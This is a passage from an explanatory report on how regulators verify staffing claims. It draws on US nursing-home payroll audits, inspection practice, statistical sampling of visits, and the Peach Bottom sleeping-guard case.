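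Researchers could separate those two causes by comparing each home's form with its payroll data for the same two weeks, since homes filed both for more than a year. Any remaining difference could not be due to timing, so it would have to come from different counting rules, careless or false answers on the form, or errors in the payroll data. HHS OIG's *CMS’s Processes Were Not Effective in Ensuring the Accuracy of Staffing Information* shows that errors in the payroll data are a serious possibility.

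Missing answers are a particular problem when organisations with something to hide are less likely to reply. Inspectors handed over form CMS-671 in person, so a home would have found it hard to ignore, but the home could still leave questions unanswered. Missouri told homes with no hours to report for a service to leave the box blank rather than enter a zero, so a reader couldn't tell whether a blank meant that nobody had worked those hours or that the administrator had missed the question.

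About 91 percent of the homes required to submit their own payroll data had done so by the deadline of 14 February 2017, according to CMS's *Staffing Data Submission Update* (2017). Suppose 95 percent of those homes reported a nurse on duty every day. The true share among all homes would be 86 percent if none of the missing homes had a nurse every day, and 95.5 percent if all of them did. That range is narrow enough to be useful. If only 40 percent of homes had filed, the same calculation would give a range from 38 to 98 percent.

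CMS later penalised missing data. Kaiser Health News found that in July 2018 CMS gave 1,387 of 15,616 homes the lowest staffing rating because they had gone too many days without a registered nurse or had failed to provide data proving otherwise. Penalising homes for not replying encourages them to reply, but it also gives poorly staffed homes a reason to send false figures, so it works best when the regulator also checks some of the replies.

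Deliberate misreporting is the hardest cause of error to establish, because a lie and a mistake can produce the same number. A regulator can look for signs of it, such as many homes reporting just enough hours to earn another star, or errors that persist after the regulator has clarified the instructions. These signs would not prove that a particular administrator lied. That would require evidence of what the administrator knew when signing, such as a timesheet that contradicted the form.

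### Evidence from other self-reports

Nursing homes also report injuries and illnesses among their residents, and researchers can check some of those reports against hospital records. In *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* (2023), Sanghavi and Chen checked such reports from 13,179 homes. They used Medicare hospital records from 2011 to 2017 to identify residents whom a hospital had treated mainly for a serious fall injury or a severe pressure ulcer (a deep wound caused by prolonged pressure on the skin). They then looked for the same event in the assessment that the home had to complete when the resident went to hospital.

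Homes reported 60.0 percent of 98,669 serious falls and 67.7 percent of 39,894 pressure ulcers. The researchers included only residents who returned to the same home within a day of leaving hospital, so the homes probably knew about the hospital stays. This makes it less likely that they failed to report out of ignorance, although the study doesn't show why they did.

Under-reporting made homes look safer. Among long-stay residents, the homes that reported fewer than half of their serious falls had a published fall rate of 2.63 percent, compared with 3.71 percent for the homes that reported the most. In hospital records, the two groups had almost the same rate of admissions for such falls, at 1.2 and 1.3 per 100 residents. People choosing a home by its published fall rate would therefore have tended to favour homes that left out the most falls.

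Accuracy on one measure was also a poor guide to accuracy on the other. In states where homes reported a larger share of their serious falls, they tended to report a smaller share of pressure ulcers among long-stay residents. A regulator that has verified one of an organisation's survey answers therefore shouldn't assume that the others are equally reliable.

Errors in self-reporting depend on the question, how easily the organisation can answer it and what the organisation gains from a favourable answer. Counting nurses' hours, recording injuries and describing the work of a data protection officer are different tasks, so neither 12 percent nor 60 percent is a general error rate for self-reporting.

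Reported infection-control staffing can depend heavily on how the question is worded. The home in the earlier example, where four nurses share the work, could truthfully report four infection-control nurses, one full-time equivalent, or less than half of one. Before relying on the results, a regulator would need to ask for the hours spent on infection control and compare some of the answers with time logs.

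Payroll records are less useful for checking whether a data protection officer has enough time and independence, and the manager who completes the survey may be the person limiting both. The regulator could ask the officer the same questions separately. If the two accounts differed, the regulator would have a reason to investigate, although neither account would prove the other false.

Inaccurate surveys also weaken the research that regulators base their rules on. Some studies have not found the expected link between higher staffing and fewer hospital admissions. Mukamel and colleagues reported that reviewers of this research thought one likely reason was its reliance on the old inspection-based staffing data. If a study uses the wrong staffing level for many homes, it will tend to underestimate any benefit of having more nurses.

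### When a survey is good enough

A survey can be adequate for describing a sector as a whole, for example roughly how many organisations have an infection-control nurse or which regions have the fewest. For this to work, most organisations need to reply, and they all need to understand the questions in the same way. Their answers are likely to be more accurate if they gain nothing by exaggerating.

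The regulator can measure the remaining error by checking a random sample. Suppose 1,000 homes say they have a full-time infection-control nurse, and the regulator asks 200 of them for contracts and time logs. If 30 can't support their claim, the error rate is about 15 percent, or between 10 and 20 percent after allowing for chance. The regulator can estimate that between 800 and 900 of the 1,000 homes really have such a nurse.

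If every nursing home overstates its staffing by the same proportion, their ranking doesn't change. CMS assigned staffing stars by comparing homes with one another, so many kept their rating in 2018 even though payroll data showed fewer staff than they had reported. But for-profit homes had the largest discrepancies, so a ranking based on self-reports would probably have favoured them.

A regulator that asks the same questions every year can detect changes in staffing as long as the errors in the answers stay about the same. But if it starts publishing the answers or attaching penalties to them, organisations have a new reason to exaggerate, and reported staffing may rise without any new hiring.

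Regulators can also use surveys to decide where to send inspectors. Admitting a shortfall is usually against an organisation's interest, so that answer deserves more weight than a claim to have met the minimum. The organisation may still have a waiver or have misread the question, so the regulator should check before imposing a fine. Inspectors should also visit some organisations that report no shortfall, because otherwise those that lie will escape attention.

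A survey alone can't prove that a particular organisation complies. Suppose a home in New York, where the required average is 3.5 nursing hours per resident per day, reports 3.7 on a survey. If it has overstated its staffing by the average margin that Kaiser Health News found, the true figure is about 3.3 and the home is breaking the law. But it may be one of the homes that reported accurately. A home that reports 4.5 would still pass after the same correction, so it is a lower priority for a visit. It could still be breaking the law, because its own error could be much larger than the average.

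Checking a sample of other homes doesn't remove this uncertainty. In the example with 1,000 homes, the regulator can estimate that about 120 of the 800 unchecked homes lack the nurse they claim to have, but it can't tell which ones without asking for their records too.

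## Checking returns against payroll and other records

A regulator needs the records behind nursing homes' survey answers to find out which homes lack the nurse they claim to have. It could request contracts and time logs after every survey. US nursing homes instead take the figures they report in the Payroll-Based Journal from pay and timekeeping records.

Homes still report the journal data themselves, as the HHS Office of Inspector General noted in its 2020 review. But a false figure in the journal, unlike one on the old survey form, should conflict with another document.

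### What a home files

Nursing homes file staffing records once a quarter. For each worker and each day, the records give the hours, the job category and whether the worker is an employee or a contractor. There are 40 job categories, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *CMS Use of Data on Nursing Home Staffing* (2021). Homes must report nine types of nursing staff and 23 other types, such as therapists, and may report eight more.

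Each day ends at midnight, so a night shift is split between two dates. In training slides by SimpleLTC (2024), which sells reporting software to nursing homes, a shift from 11 p.m. on 5 April to 7 a.m. on 6 April counts as one hour on the 5th and seven on the 6th. These figures don't subtract the meal break, which would reduce the total from eight hours to 7.5.

The half-hour meal deduction applies to every eight hours of work, even if the worker took no break, so nobody can have more than 22.5 hours recorded in a day. *CMS Publishes Updates to PBJ Manual and FAQs*, a notice from the nursing-home trade group AHCA/NCAL, mentions this limit among the June 2025 updates. If the home already treats the breaks as unpaid, it doesn't deduct them again. In SimpleLTC's example, someone who is at work for 17 hours, with two unpaid half-hour breaks, has 16 hours in the journal.

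CMS's *PBJ Policy Manual FAQ* (2018) explains that some homes pay for meal breaks and others don't. Without a standard deduction, a home that paid for breaks would appear to have more staff than one that didn't. The law firm Bricker's *CMS directive orders state agencies to increase weekend surveys* points out that payroll also can't show how much of a break someone spent working. The journal therefore omits half an hour of work by a nurse who answers call bells throughout her lunch, an inaccuracy CMS accepted to make homes comparable.

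Nurses' hours, including those of registered nurses doing administrative work, count only if worked on site. LeadingAge New York's *CMS Updates PBJ Policy Manual and Associated FAQs* (2025) describes this as a clarification in the June 2025 manual.

Salaried staff are harder to record because their pay doesn't change with their hours. In another set of slides, SimpleLTC (2024) tells homes to leave out salaried staff's paid leave and log their shifts in case of an audit. A home can report extra hours if it pays a bonus for them, but the bonus must correspond directly to the hours worked and be distinguishable from other payments.

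The same slides suggest that homes consider adjusting a salaried nurse's reported hours to include weekend shifts for which she got no extra pay. This seems to mean moving some of her paid hours from a weekday to the Saturday she worked. That may make the journal more accurate, but her payslip is the same either way, so the only evidence that she worked on Saturday is the home's own log.

Homes count agency staff they pay through another company. They leave out people whom Medicare or another insurer pays directly, such as visiting physicians and hospice nurses, so a resident may regularly see a nurse who isn't included in the home's figures.

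### How an auditor traces an hour

CMS and a contractor compare the hours a home submitted with the hours it paid staff to work over the same period, according to *How to Audit Your PBJ Staffing Reports*, a guide on an Oklahoma state website. The submitted hours sometimes differ from other records for ordinary reasons. Provider Magazine's *5 CMS Staffing Compliance Issues To Address Before Survey* lists staff who call in sick, substitutes missing from the schedule, and changes to workers' job codes.

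*Follow-Up Assessment on Previously Issued Inspections Recommendations* (2024), from the Texas HHS Office of Inspector General, gives a detailed example. State auditors had found errors at Liberty Health Care Center in 2022 and returned to see whether the home had fixed them. They compared 22 timesheets from two days in early 2023 with the journal.

The journal listed too many hours for four of the 22 nurses because the home had not deducted all their meal breaks. Its payroll software deducted missing breaks automatically at the end of each pay period, but not from hours that staff added or changed afterwards, for example when someone had forgotten to clock in.

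Six of the timesheets belonged to agency staff, who signed in and out through a mobile app. The home's payroll coordinator typed their hours into the payroll system by hand, and the hours recorded there were too high for two of the six. The home used the payroll system to produce its federal return, so an auditor who compared only the return and the payroll records would probably have found that they matched. The Texas auditors found the mistakes by checking the timesheets from the app.

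After the first inspection, the home had arranged for a supervisor to help check these entries every two weeks, but the errors continued. Six timesheets are far too few to estimate how common such mistakes are, but they show why an auditor should return after a home promises to improve. The Texas HHS Office of Inspector General's *Inspection follow-up finds all recommendations implemented* reports that the correction worked at another home, Mira Vista, which had reprogrammed its timekeeping system to deduct a full hour from shifts of 16 hours or more.

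### What a bad return costs a home

Before visiting a home, federal inspectors check whether it has filed its staffing data. If it hasn't, CMS tells them to issue a citation at level F. On the federal scale from A to L, F means a widespread problem that has caused no actual harm but could cause more than minimal harm.

CMS can also cut the home's staffing rating to one star. It announced in 2018 that it would do so when data were missing or an audit found significant discrepancies. Losing stars may worry an owner more than the citation does, because the home can lose business as a result.

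A home can receive the same citation for reporting too few hours. *June, 2024 Kansas Survey Findings* (2024), a digest of inspection results, describes a home whose journal showed gaps in 24-hour licensed nurse coverage on ten dates. Inspectors checked the time-clock data, found that a licensed nurse had been on duty throughout, and cited the home at level F for an inaccurate return.

If the state had fined the home for missing nurses based on the journal alone, it would have punished a violation that never happened. The time clock corrected this error because it recorded when people arrived and left, which the journal does not. The citation was still reasonable, since residents' families and inspectors rely on the published figures. But the mistake made the home look worse, and the home received the same level of citation as one that files nothing.

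### The audit of June 2026

Individual cases can't show how accurate the journal is nationally. In its audit of *CMS's Processes*, HHS OIG took 100 sampled items from the registered-nurse hours that homes had reported for March 2024 and asked for the supporting records. In 45 of the items, it found hours that the records did not support under the reporting rules, a net total of 748.5 hours. For two more items, covering 336 hours, the homes provided no documents, so the auditors could not verify those hours.

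Each item seems to have been one nurse's hours for the month. The two undocumented items average 168 hours, the total for a nurse working eight hours on each of the 21 weekdays in March 2024.

From this sample, HHS OIG estimated that homes nationally had reported unsupported hours for about 53,000 registered nurses, or 42 percent of them. Those hours came to about 938,000, or 5 percent of the total. With a sample of 100, the true percentage of nurses could easily be several points higher or lower.

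LeadingAge, an association of care providers, listed the causes when the audit came out. They differ greatly in what they meant for residents:

| Error in the return | Was a licensed nurse available to residents? | Effect on the home's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Hours that nobody worked | No | Too high |
| Training, off-site work and other time away from the nurse's main job | Usually not | Too high |
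| Work by nurses without a proper licence | No, although someone was there | Too high |
| Meal breaks | Yes, if the nurse worked through them | Too high under the rules |
| Hours for which the home did not pay | Yes, if the nurse worked them | Too high under the rules |
| Paid work that the home left out | Yes | Too low |

Unsupported hours aren't necessarily invented, because some may represent real care that the rules exclude. Others may reflect honest confusion, for example if a nursing home counted paperwork that a nurse did remotely more than a year before CMS clarified that administrative hours must be on site. Payroll records can also accurately show hours that should not count, such as those of someone whose licence has expired. To find that error, an auditor has to check the licensing register as well.

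The 748.5 hours is a net figure, so over-reported and under-reported hours offset each other. If a home reports 30 hours too many for one nurse and 10 too few for another, the net error is 20 hours, although 40 are wrong. Some homes left out hours that their nurses had worked, so total misreporting in the sample was probably larger than 748.5 hours.

The 938,000 unsupported hours average about 18 for each of the 53,000 affected nurses that month. Meal breaks can't easily explain an average that high. A nurse who worked every weekday in March 2024 had 21 shifts, so failing to deduct a half-hour break from each would add only 10.5 hours. Unless many homes allowed much longer breaks, some nurses' records must contain larger errors, such as several days of training or whole shifts they never worked.

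### Two verdicts on the same system

In its 2021 review, the HHS Office of Inspector General concluded that CMS had a "robust process" for ensuring that nurse staffing data were reliable, but lacked similar processes for other staff. Its 2026 audit concluded that CMS's processes were not effective.

The journal may have become less accurate, but the two reviews also used different methods. In the first, the inspector general's staff analysed the reported data, interviewed CMS experts, read CMS's documents and surveyed state agencies. In the second, auditors compared individual nurses' hours with the homes' records. The second method gives much better evidence of whether the figures are right, because a process that seems thorough can still let errors through.

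The earlier criticism about other staff applies to some of the posts a home must fill, such as medical director and dietitian (or another qualified nutrition professional), because these are not nursing posts. The 2021 review therefore gives a regulator little reason to trust the journal on them, and the 2026 audit covered only registered nurses.

HHS OIG made four recommendations to CMS in 2026:

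- consider the audit's results when choosing homes for follow-up audits;
- require its auditor to check whether homes have corrected problems found in earlier audits;
- teach homes about the updated reporting guidance;
- tell homes regularly which errors its audits most often find.

*OIG Sees Much Room for Improvement in PBJ Reporting* (Connole, 2026) reports that CMS accepted the first and third of HHS OIG's four recommendations, rejected one of the other two, and took no position on the remaining one. All four remain open, and HHS OIG expects updates between December 2026 and February 2027.

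The second recommendation may be the most useful. According to NursingHome411's *Senior Care Policy Briefing* (2026), a newsletter from an advocacy group for residents, the audit found that CMS had failed to make sure homes corrected known reporting problems. The Texas inspectors found the continuing errors at Liberty only because they went back.

### How 5 percent can affect 42 percent of nurses

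The audit's two percentages can both be right if only a small share of each affected nurse's hours was wrong. Suppose 100 nurses each have 150 reported hours in a month, for a total of 15,000. If 42 of them have 18 unsupported hours each, the error is 756 hours, or about 5 percent of the total. Those 18 hours are 12 percent of each affected nurse's reported time.

The two figures suit different purposes. A researcher who wants to know roughly how much registered nursing the country's homes provide can probably tolerate an error of 5 percent. An inspector checking whether a particular nurse worked on a particular Sunday should pay more attention to the 42 percent. That figure is the share of nurses with at least one wrong entry in the month, so the share of daily entries that were wrong could be lower.

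Whether an error hides a violation depends more on how it is spread across days than on its total size. For example, a home might report exactly one registered nurse on an eight-hour shift every day of a 31-day month. If it forgot to deduct half-hour meal breaks, it overstated its hours by 15.5 but still met the eight-hour rule every day. If it deducted the breaks but reported two shifts that nobody worked, it overstated its hours by 15 and had no registered nurse on two days.

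Larger homes can lose more registered-nurse hours and still meet the minimum. A home with about 37 such hours a day could lose 18 on a single day, and the remaining 19 would be enough if at least eight were consecutive.

When a rule sets a minimum average, a home's margin above it matters, as it does with survey answers. If 5 percent of its reported nursing hours were unsupported, a home in New York would have to report about 3.68 hours per resident per day to have the required 3.5 supported hours.

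However, the audit did not examine aides or other licensed nurses, and registered nurses provide only a small part of the care. In a home with 0.41 registered-nurse hours per resident, a 5 percent error in those hours lowers the overall average by 0.02 hours, which would matter only if the home were almost exactly at the limit.

### The days that CMS doesn't flag

CMS alerts states only about homes with zero registered-nurse hours, a gap that the inspector general criticised in the 2025 evaluation. Suppose the night shift in SimpleLTC's example was the only registered-nurse shift on 5 and 6 April. The journal would show one hour on the 5th and seven on the 6th, before the meal break is deducted. Neither day would qualify for an alert, although the building had no registered nurse for 40 of the 48 hours.

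A wider list could use the 7.5-hour threshold from the inspector general's 2020 review, which allows for the meal break. Some flagged homes would still have a waiver or a mistake in their return, as in Kansas, but checking them seems worth the inspector's time because it would also find homes that have a nurse for only an hour or two.

States also told the evaluators that they needed more detail about homes with a one-star staffing rating, such as whether a home was short of nurse aides. CMS identifies these homes as at risk of having too few staff but doesn't explain which part of their staffing is the problem. HHS OIG recommended that CMS give states more analysis and guidance. CMS responded that it had already done so, but HHS OIG still lists the recommendation as open.

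An inspector who knows that the problem is a lack of aides can ask for the aides' schedules and time-clock records. Without knowing this, the inspector may spend the visit examining positions that are adequately staffed.

### When someone falsifies the records

A home can falsify payroll records, but this usually takes more effort than falsifying a survey. If it invents a Sunday shift for a nurse on hourly pay, it must either pay her for the shift or create a payslip that doesn't match its bank payments. The nurse may also notice the false entry. She has a reason to complain about missing hours, and the home has a reason not to pay for hours she didn't work, so each has some interest in keeping the other's figures accurate.

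That protection weakens when the penalty for understaffing is more than the wages for a shift. At a hypothetical wage of $40 an hour, an eight-hour shift costs $320. With a penalty of $2,000 a day, as in New York, a dishonest home could save money by paying a nurse for work she never did. If the nurse is salaried, the home wouldn't have to pay extra, because moving some of her recorded hours to a Sunday when no nurse worked doesn't change her pay.

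The NursingHome411 newsletter describes a recent report by the news outlet Hunterbrook in which caregivers, former employees and residents from one chain's homes alleged understaffing and falsified payroll, among other problems. These claims are unproven, and the newsletter does not make clear how many people alleged falsification or whether documents supported the claims. They give an auditor reason to examine those homes' records, but they are little evidence of how common falsification is.

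The auditor would need records that the home can't easily change to match the false return. A staffing agency keeps its own timesheets, for instance, and a bank keeps a record of payments. The auditor could also check the staffing notice that homes post for visitors. A home that later adds a nurse to its payroll data would have to alter its copy of the notice too, and a visitor might have photographed the original.

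Auditors can also check records of care. If a nurse is listed as working all Sunday but did not sign for any medicine or update any resident's notes, the auditor should ask what she was doing. She may have spent the day supervising others, so the missing entries don't prove that she was away.

### Payment, presence and work

A genuine payslip and a record of the bank payment are good evidence that an organisation paid someone. For hourly workers, they are also fairly good evidence of how many hours the person worked, because both sides had money at stake. They are much weaker evidence of when the person worked, especially for salaried staff.

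A time clock is better evidence of presence. Mira Vista's employees clock in with a fingerprint, which makes it difficult for one nurse to clock in for another. But if someone forgets or the system fails, the payroll coordinator enters the hours by hand with a supervisor's approval. An auditor with limited time should look closely at these manual entries, because they caused both kinds of error at Liberty and also make a false shift easy to hide. Even a genuine fingerprint shows only that the nurse was there when she clocked in or out, and she could have left in between.

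None of these records shows whether someone did the work of a required post. In the earlier example of four nurses sharing infection control, payroll would correctly show 130 hours a week, although only 18 of those went to infection control. The home could record those 18 hours under a separate job code, but the auditor would still depend on the nurses or their manager to use the code honestly. Likewise, a data protection officer's payslip would look the same if the officer spent four days a week on unrelated legal work.

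## Inspecting the site

An inspector who visits the office can ask about things payroll records can't show, such as what a data protection officer has done lately and whether colleagues know who the officer is. But visits are expensive, and an inspector sees only a few days of the year.

US nursing home inspectors check staffing with a CMS form called the *Sufficient and Competent Nurse Staffing Review*. Under the March 2025 version, they study payroll data before the visit, then examine time records, watch how staff care for residents and interview people at the home.

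### Choosing the site and the hour

The inspectors first look at a report on the home drawn from the Payroll-Based Journal. CMS's *State Operations Manual* requires them to use it at every recertification inspection, the regular visit that decides whether a home can stay in Medicare and Medicaid. The report has five warning flags:

- no registered-nurse hours;
- gaps in round-the-clock cover by licensed nurses;
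- very low weekend staffing;
- a one-star staffing rating;
- no payroll data filed.

Payroll data can also affect which day inspectors visit. States must conduct at least 10 percent of their regular inspections on weekends, before 8 a.m., or after 6 p.m. CMS (2018) added that at least half of these off-hours visits must be on weekends, and that states must use its list of homes with low weekend staffing to choose which homes to visit. According to McKnight's, the list contains the tenth of homes in each state with the lowest weekend nurse staffing.

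Every state has a lowest tenth, so being on the list doesn't show that a home has broken a rule. A home in a state where weekend staffing is generally poor could stay off the list despite having fewer nurses than a listed home in another state.

Together, the two minimums require only 5 percent of inspections to be at weekends, which make up 29 percent of the week. About 15,000 homes are inspected roughly once a year each, so the minimum is about 750 weekend inspections. The list has about 1,500 homes, so states that did no more than the minimum would reach half of them in a year.

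Weekends deserve more attention than that. In data from 2017 and 2018, Williams and colleagues found that about 20 percent of homes had at least one weekend day in the quarter without a registered nurse. Only 8 percent had a weekday without one, even though a week has more weekdays than weekend days.

### Comparing the roster with the people present

An inspector can ask for the roster on arrival, before anyone has time to change it, then walk through the building looking for the people listed. CMS's *Sufficient Nursing Staff Review* (2013), an older version of the form, told inspectors to compare the nurses they saw with the schedule and ask the person in charge to explain any discrepancies. If the roster lists three nurses and the inspector finds two, the third may be off sick, at the hospital with a resident, or working at another home in the same chain.

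Inspectors using the 2013 form also relied on the schedule to decide whether the home had the required cover. CMS no longer accepts a schedule as proof, because it shows only who was supposed to work. Under the 2025 form, when the payroll report flags dates without a nurse, the home must produce timecards, timesheets or payroll information that clearly shows one was there. If it can't do so for even one of those days, inspectors must cite it.

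The home therefore has to prove it had a nurse on those dates. That seems fair because the home keeps the records, but a home that staffed the shift and lost the timesheet receives the same citation as one that left the shift empty.

Inspectors check licences and certificates by examining personnel files. If they have concerns about the competence of nurse aides, they must review at least five files, including those of any aides who caused the concern. They check, among other things, that the home consulted the state registry as required, reviewed each aide's performance in the past year and provided at least 12 hours of training.

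If four of a home's 40 aides have no valid certificate, a random sample of five files would miss all four 57 percent of the time. Including aides whose work looked poor should improve the odds of finding them, if the uncertified aides are the ones who make visible mistakes. An inspector could instead copy the names of everyone on duty and look them up in the registry, which would also catch forged certificates.

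### Questions for staff, residents and the post-holder

Interviews can provide evidence about days when no inspector was there. Under the 2025 form, inspectors ask nurses and aides how many residents they usually look after, whether they can finish their work, and how often the home asks them to stay late or come in early. Frequent requests suggest that the home has trouble filling shifts. Inspectors also ask residents and their families about long waits and whether weekends are worse.

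If the payroll report flags low weekend staffing, the inspectors must interview at least two more front-line workers, who may be cooks, cleaners or maintenance staff. Among other things, they ask whether the home has ever cancelled weekend activities because there weren't enough staff to get residents up and dressed. A cleaner may know this as well as a nurse, and a manager is less likely to have prepared the cleaner for questions about nursing.

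Inspectors also look for the effects of short staffing, such as residents still in bed mid-morning or sedated for the staff's convenience. If staff seem slow to respond, inspectors time how long they take to answer a call bell. These signs can also appear in a badly run home with plenty of staff, so they are better evidence of poor care than of an empty post.

An inspector needs to talk to the person in a post to find out whether they hold it in name only. CMS suggests asking the director of nursing how the nursing home assesses its staff's skills. If the director can't explain this, CMS treats it as a possible sign that the assessments have broken down. Inspectors also ask how often the home fails to replace someone who calls in sick.

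The same approach would work for a nurse in charge of infection control. An inspector could:

1. choose an infection from last month's records and ask the nurse what she did about it;
2. ask for her dated notes from that week;
3. ask for an example of something the home changed on her advice, and something it refused to change;
4. ask two aides whom they would call if several residents fell ill at once.

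Someone who holds the title but doesn't do the work could probably recite the home's infection policy, but would find it much harder to produce several weeks of notes at short notice. If both aides named somebody else, the inspector should find out who really runs infection control. The home may have a capable person doing the work under another title, which is a less serious problem than having nobody.

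### What homes do when they expect a visit

Inspectors may not see typical conditions if the home knew they were coming. States should inspect each nursing home at least once every 15 months, so a home last inspected 14 months ago can expect another inspection within weeks, unless the state is running late.

Geng and colleagues found signs of such preparation in the payroll data. Staffing rose in the week before the annual inspection, peaked during the inspection week and then dropped, according to Physician's Weekly.

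Huang and Hirth used daily staffing records for all of Oklahoma's nursing homes from 2007 to 2012 and found that staffing rose by an average of 6.3 percent during an inspection. The estimate comes from one state and is more than a decade old, so the national figure today could be quite different.

An increase of 6.3 percent can still change the result of an inspection. A home with 100 residents and the average staffing of 3.85 hours per resident per day would add about 24 staff hours a day, or three shifts. If New York's inspectors judged homes by their staffing on the day of the visit, a home that normally provided 3.3 hours would appear to provide 3.5 and meet the state's minimum.

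A home can also improve its ratio by having fewer residents. In a home with 340 staff hours a day, going from 100 residents to 97 raises the ratio from 3.4 to 3.5 hours per resident with no added staff time. According to the Center for Medicare Advocacy's summary of a nationwide study by Chen and Dillender (2025), homes increased staff hours, reduced admissions and temporarily discharged more residents during inspections. Staffing returned to its earlier level as soon as the inspection ended. For-profit homes were more likely than others to add hours and cut admissions.

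Some of the extra hours may have an innocent explanation. Inspectors take up staff time with interviews and requests for documents, so managers may bring in more people to keep residents cared for. But if a home had been fixing a staffing problem, its hours should have stayed higher after the inspectors left.

According to McKnight's, Geng's co-author Grabowski did not want to penalise homes for adding staff, but thought inspectors should know whether the staffing they see is typical. Inspectors can compare it with the previous quarter's payroll data during the visit, and with data for the following weeks once the home files them. Regulators can also make visits harder to predict by adding short ones on random dates, including soon after a full inspection, when a home would otherwise expect no visit for months.

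### How many visits it takes

Even an unexpected visit will usually miss a post that is empty only some of the time. If the post is empty on 10 percent of days, an inspector who comes on a random day has a 90 percent chance of missing the problem. The chance that two random visits both miss it is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. For *n* visits, the chance of finding at least one empty day is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

The table shows the results for random visits and for two other cases in which the post is empty only on weekends. In those cases, the post is empty on 35 percent of weekend days, or 10 percent of all days.

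| Number of visits | Visits on random days of the week | Weekday visits only, all gaps at weekends | Weekend visits only, all gaps at weekends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 35% |
| 6 | 47% | 0% | 92% |
| 12 | 72% | 0% | 99% |
| 22 | 90% | 0% | more than 99% |

Inspectors are more likely to find a staffing gap that occurs only at weekends if they make six weekend visits than if they make 22 visits at random. They would never find it on weekdays, however many visits they made. If only 5 percent of visits were at weekends, as under the federal minimum, inspectors would have about a 19 percent chance of finding the gap in 12 visits.

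In the inspector general's 2018 data, 65 percent of gaps fell at weekends. If a post were empty on 10 percent of days, with the same share at weekends, an inspector would find it empty on 23 percent of weekend visits and 5 percent of weekday visits. Inspectors should therefore favour weekends but still make some weekday visits, or homes will learn that they can leave posts empty on weekdays without being caught.

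At one inspection a year, 22 visits to a nursing home would take 22 years. Visiting each of the country's 15,000 nursing homes 22 times in one year would take 330,000 visits. An inspector can do this much more cheaply by picking 22 past dates at random during one visit and asking for the time-clock records. If the records are accurate, this method has the same 90 percent chance of finding an empty day.

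The inspector can test those records by comparing the entries for the day of the visit with the people in the building. If the time clock shows a nurse at work but nobody can find her, the entries for the other 22 dates become doubtful too.

Surprise visits can produce a good estimate for a whole sector even with only one visit per site. Chaudhury, Hammer, Kremer and colleagues (2006) used them to measure teachers' attendance at primary schools in several developing countries in 2002–03. They checked in person which teachers were there rather than rely on the schools' attendance records, which can be poor. A head teacher may cover for absent staff, or may not bother to keep good records because nobody checks them.

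Suppose a regulator visits 1,000 sites once each, on random days, and finds the required post empty at 100 of them. It can estimate that such posts are empty about 10 percent of the time, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. But it can't tell whether every site leaves the post empty on one day in ten or whether a tenth of the sites never fill it.

A second round of visits to the 100 sites would help distinguish these possibilities. The inspectors would find about 10 of the posts empty again in the first case and all 100 in the second. The remedies also differ, since the first group may need better cover for sick leave and the second has to hire someone.

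### Permanent inspectors and the guards at Peach Bottom

The NRC avoids the problem of infrequent visits by stationing resident inspectors full-time at US reactors. They tour the plant, observe its work and sometimes inspect at weekends or during evening and night shifts, according to the NRC's *Review Team Findings with Respect to Inattentive Security Officers at Peach Bottom* (2008). But an inspector who works 40 hours a week is on site for less than a quarter of the time a reactor needs guarding.

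In 2007, resident inspectors at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania failed to notice that guards were sleeping on duty. The plant's owner, Exelon, employed the guards through a contractor, Wackenhut. In March, a former Wackenhut security manager wrote to the inspectors that exhausted guards were taking naps of 10 to 15 minutes or longer. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, he claimed that the guards woke up to answer their supervisors' radio checks, sometimes with help from colleagues, and then went back to sleep.

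On 30 April, four NRC security specialists began a regular week-long inspection of the plant. At least two of them knew about the letter, but the NRC had not changed the inspection to look into it. The team toured three of the plant's fortified guard towers and other security areas, and found no inattentive guards.

Exelon's own investigators interviewed nine guards and found nothing either. None belonged to the team with the sleeping guards, which was off duty at the time. The investigators also never visited the "ready room", where guards not on patrol may read, eat or relax but must be ready to respond to an attack.

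One of the guards had meanwhile been filming his colleagues in the ready room. The NRC (2007) told Senator Specter that the videos showed inattentive guards on four occasions between March and August, and that it had learned of them from a New York television station. A special inspection team confirmed that 10 guards from one team had been inattentive, on both day and night shifts. *Agency missed sleeping guards* (Daily Record/Sunday News, 2008) quotes the agency's chairman as saying, "The NRC missed it and the plant missed it."

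Some guards were not doing their jobs even though the posts were filled, and the usual evidence of staffing would not have revealed this. The guards had come to work and could answer the radio when a supervisor called. According to Exelon's records, their average working hours were also below the NRC's limits.

Having inspectors at the plant every day did not help much because the guards had warning of anyone approaching. The ready room was locked, and a filing cabinet blocked the view from outside. The towers were more than 40 feet above the ground, and a supervisor had to knock before going in. A guard who takes three 15-minute naps in a 12-hour shift is asleep for about 6 percent of the shift. An inspector who could look in silently at 22 random moments would have about a 76 percent chance of catching the guard asleep at least once. If a knock always wakes the guard, the chance is zero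 however often the inspector comes.

Interviews also failed to reveal the problem. Even after the videos became public, guards from the team told the NRC's special inspectors that they didn't know of any inattentive colleagues. As soon as the television station contacted the NRC, the resident inspectors had started checking guards more often, including outside normal hours. They found nobody inattentive, but the NRC had told Exelon about the allegation the same day, so the guards may have known to stay awake.

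The NRC's reviewers concluded that ordinary inspection methods would most likely not have caught inattentive guards in the towers and the old ready room. They may be right about those places, but resident inspectors found inattentive guards during routine tours of two other plants, Indian Point and Beaver Valley, in the same year. A permanent inspector who can walk in without warning can catch this kind of failure.

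The former manager had suggested covert methods such as hidden cameras. The reviewers were wary of such methods because they raised legal questions and because an inspector moving around covertly might startle an armed guard. They suggested that if plants installed their own cameras in towers and ready rooms, the NRC should consider using the footage. In September 2007, an NRC official asked for resident inspectors to check on a few guards or ready rooms during their weekend and off-hours inspections, without adding new ones.

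### The inspectors' own limits

Regulators often have too few inspectors to check everything they want to. One NRC security inspector told the agency's inspector general that the agency could not routinely send people to verify plants' responses to allegations. For nursing homes, CMS's inspection budget stayed at about $397 million a year from 2019 to 2022, so inflation reduced what it could buy. Congress did add about $100 million for work related to COVID-19.

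Many states have hired contractors to deal with staff shortages and overdue inspections. HHS OIG's *CMS Could Improve Oversight of States' Use of Contract Surveyors* (September 2026) reported on how well CMS oversaw this use of contractors. The auditors sent questionnaires to 14 states and examined their contracts. Those states had 84 percent of the nursing-home residents in the 25 states that reported using contractors.

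The contracts generally required inspectors to meet federal standards, with conditions such as a valid professional licence, a background check and at least one year's experience. But the states relied on the contracting companies to verify that inspectors met these conditions and made no checks of their own, although inspectors are not supposed to take a nursing home's word about its staff.

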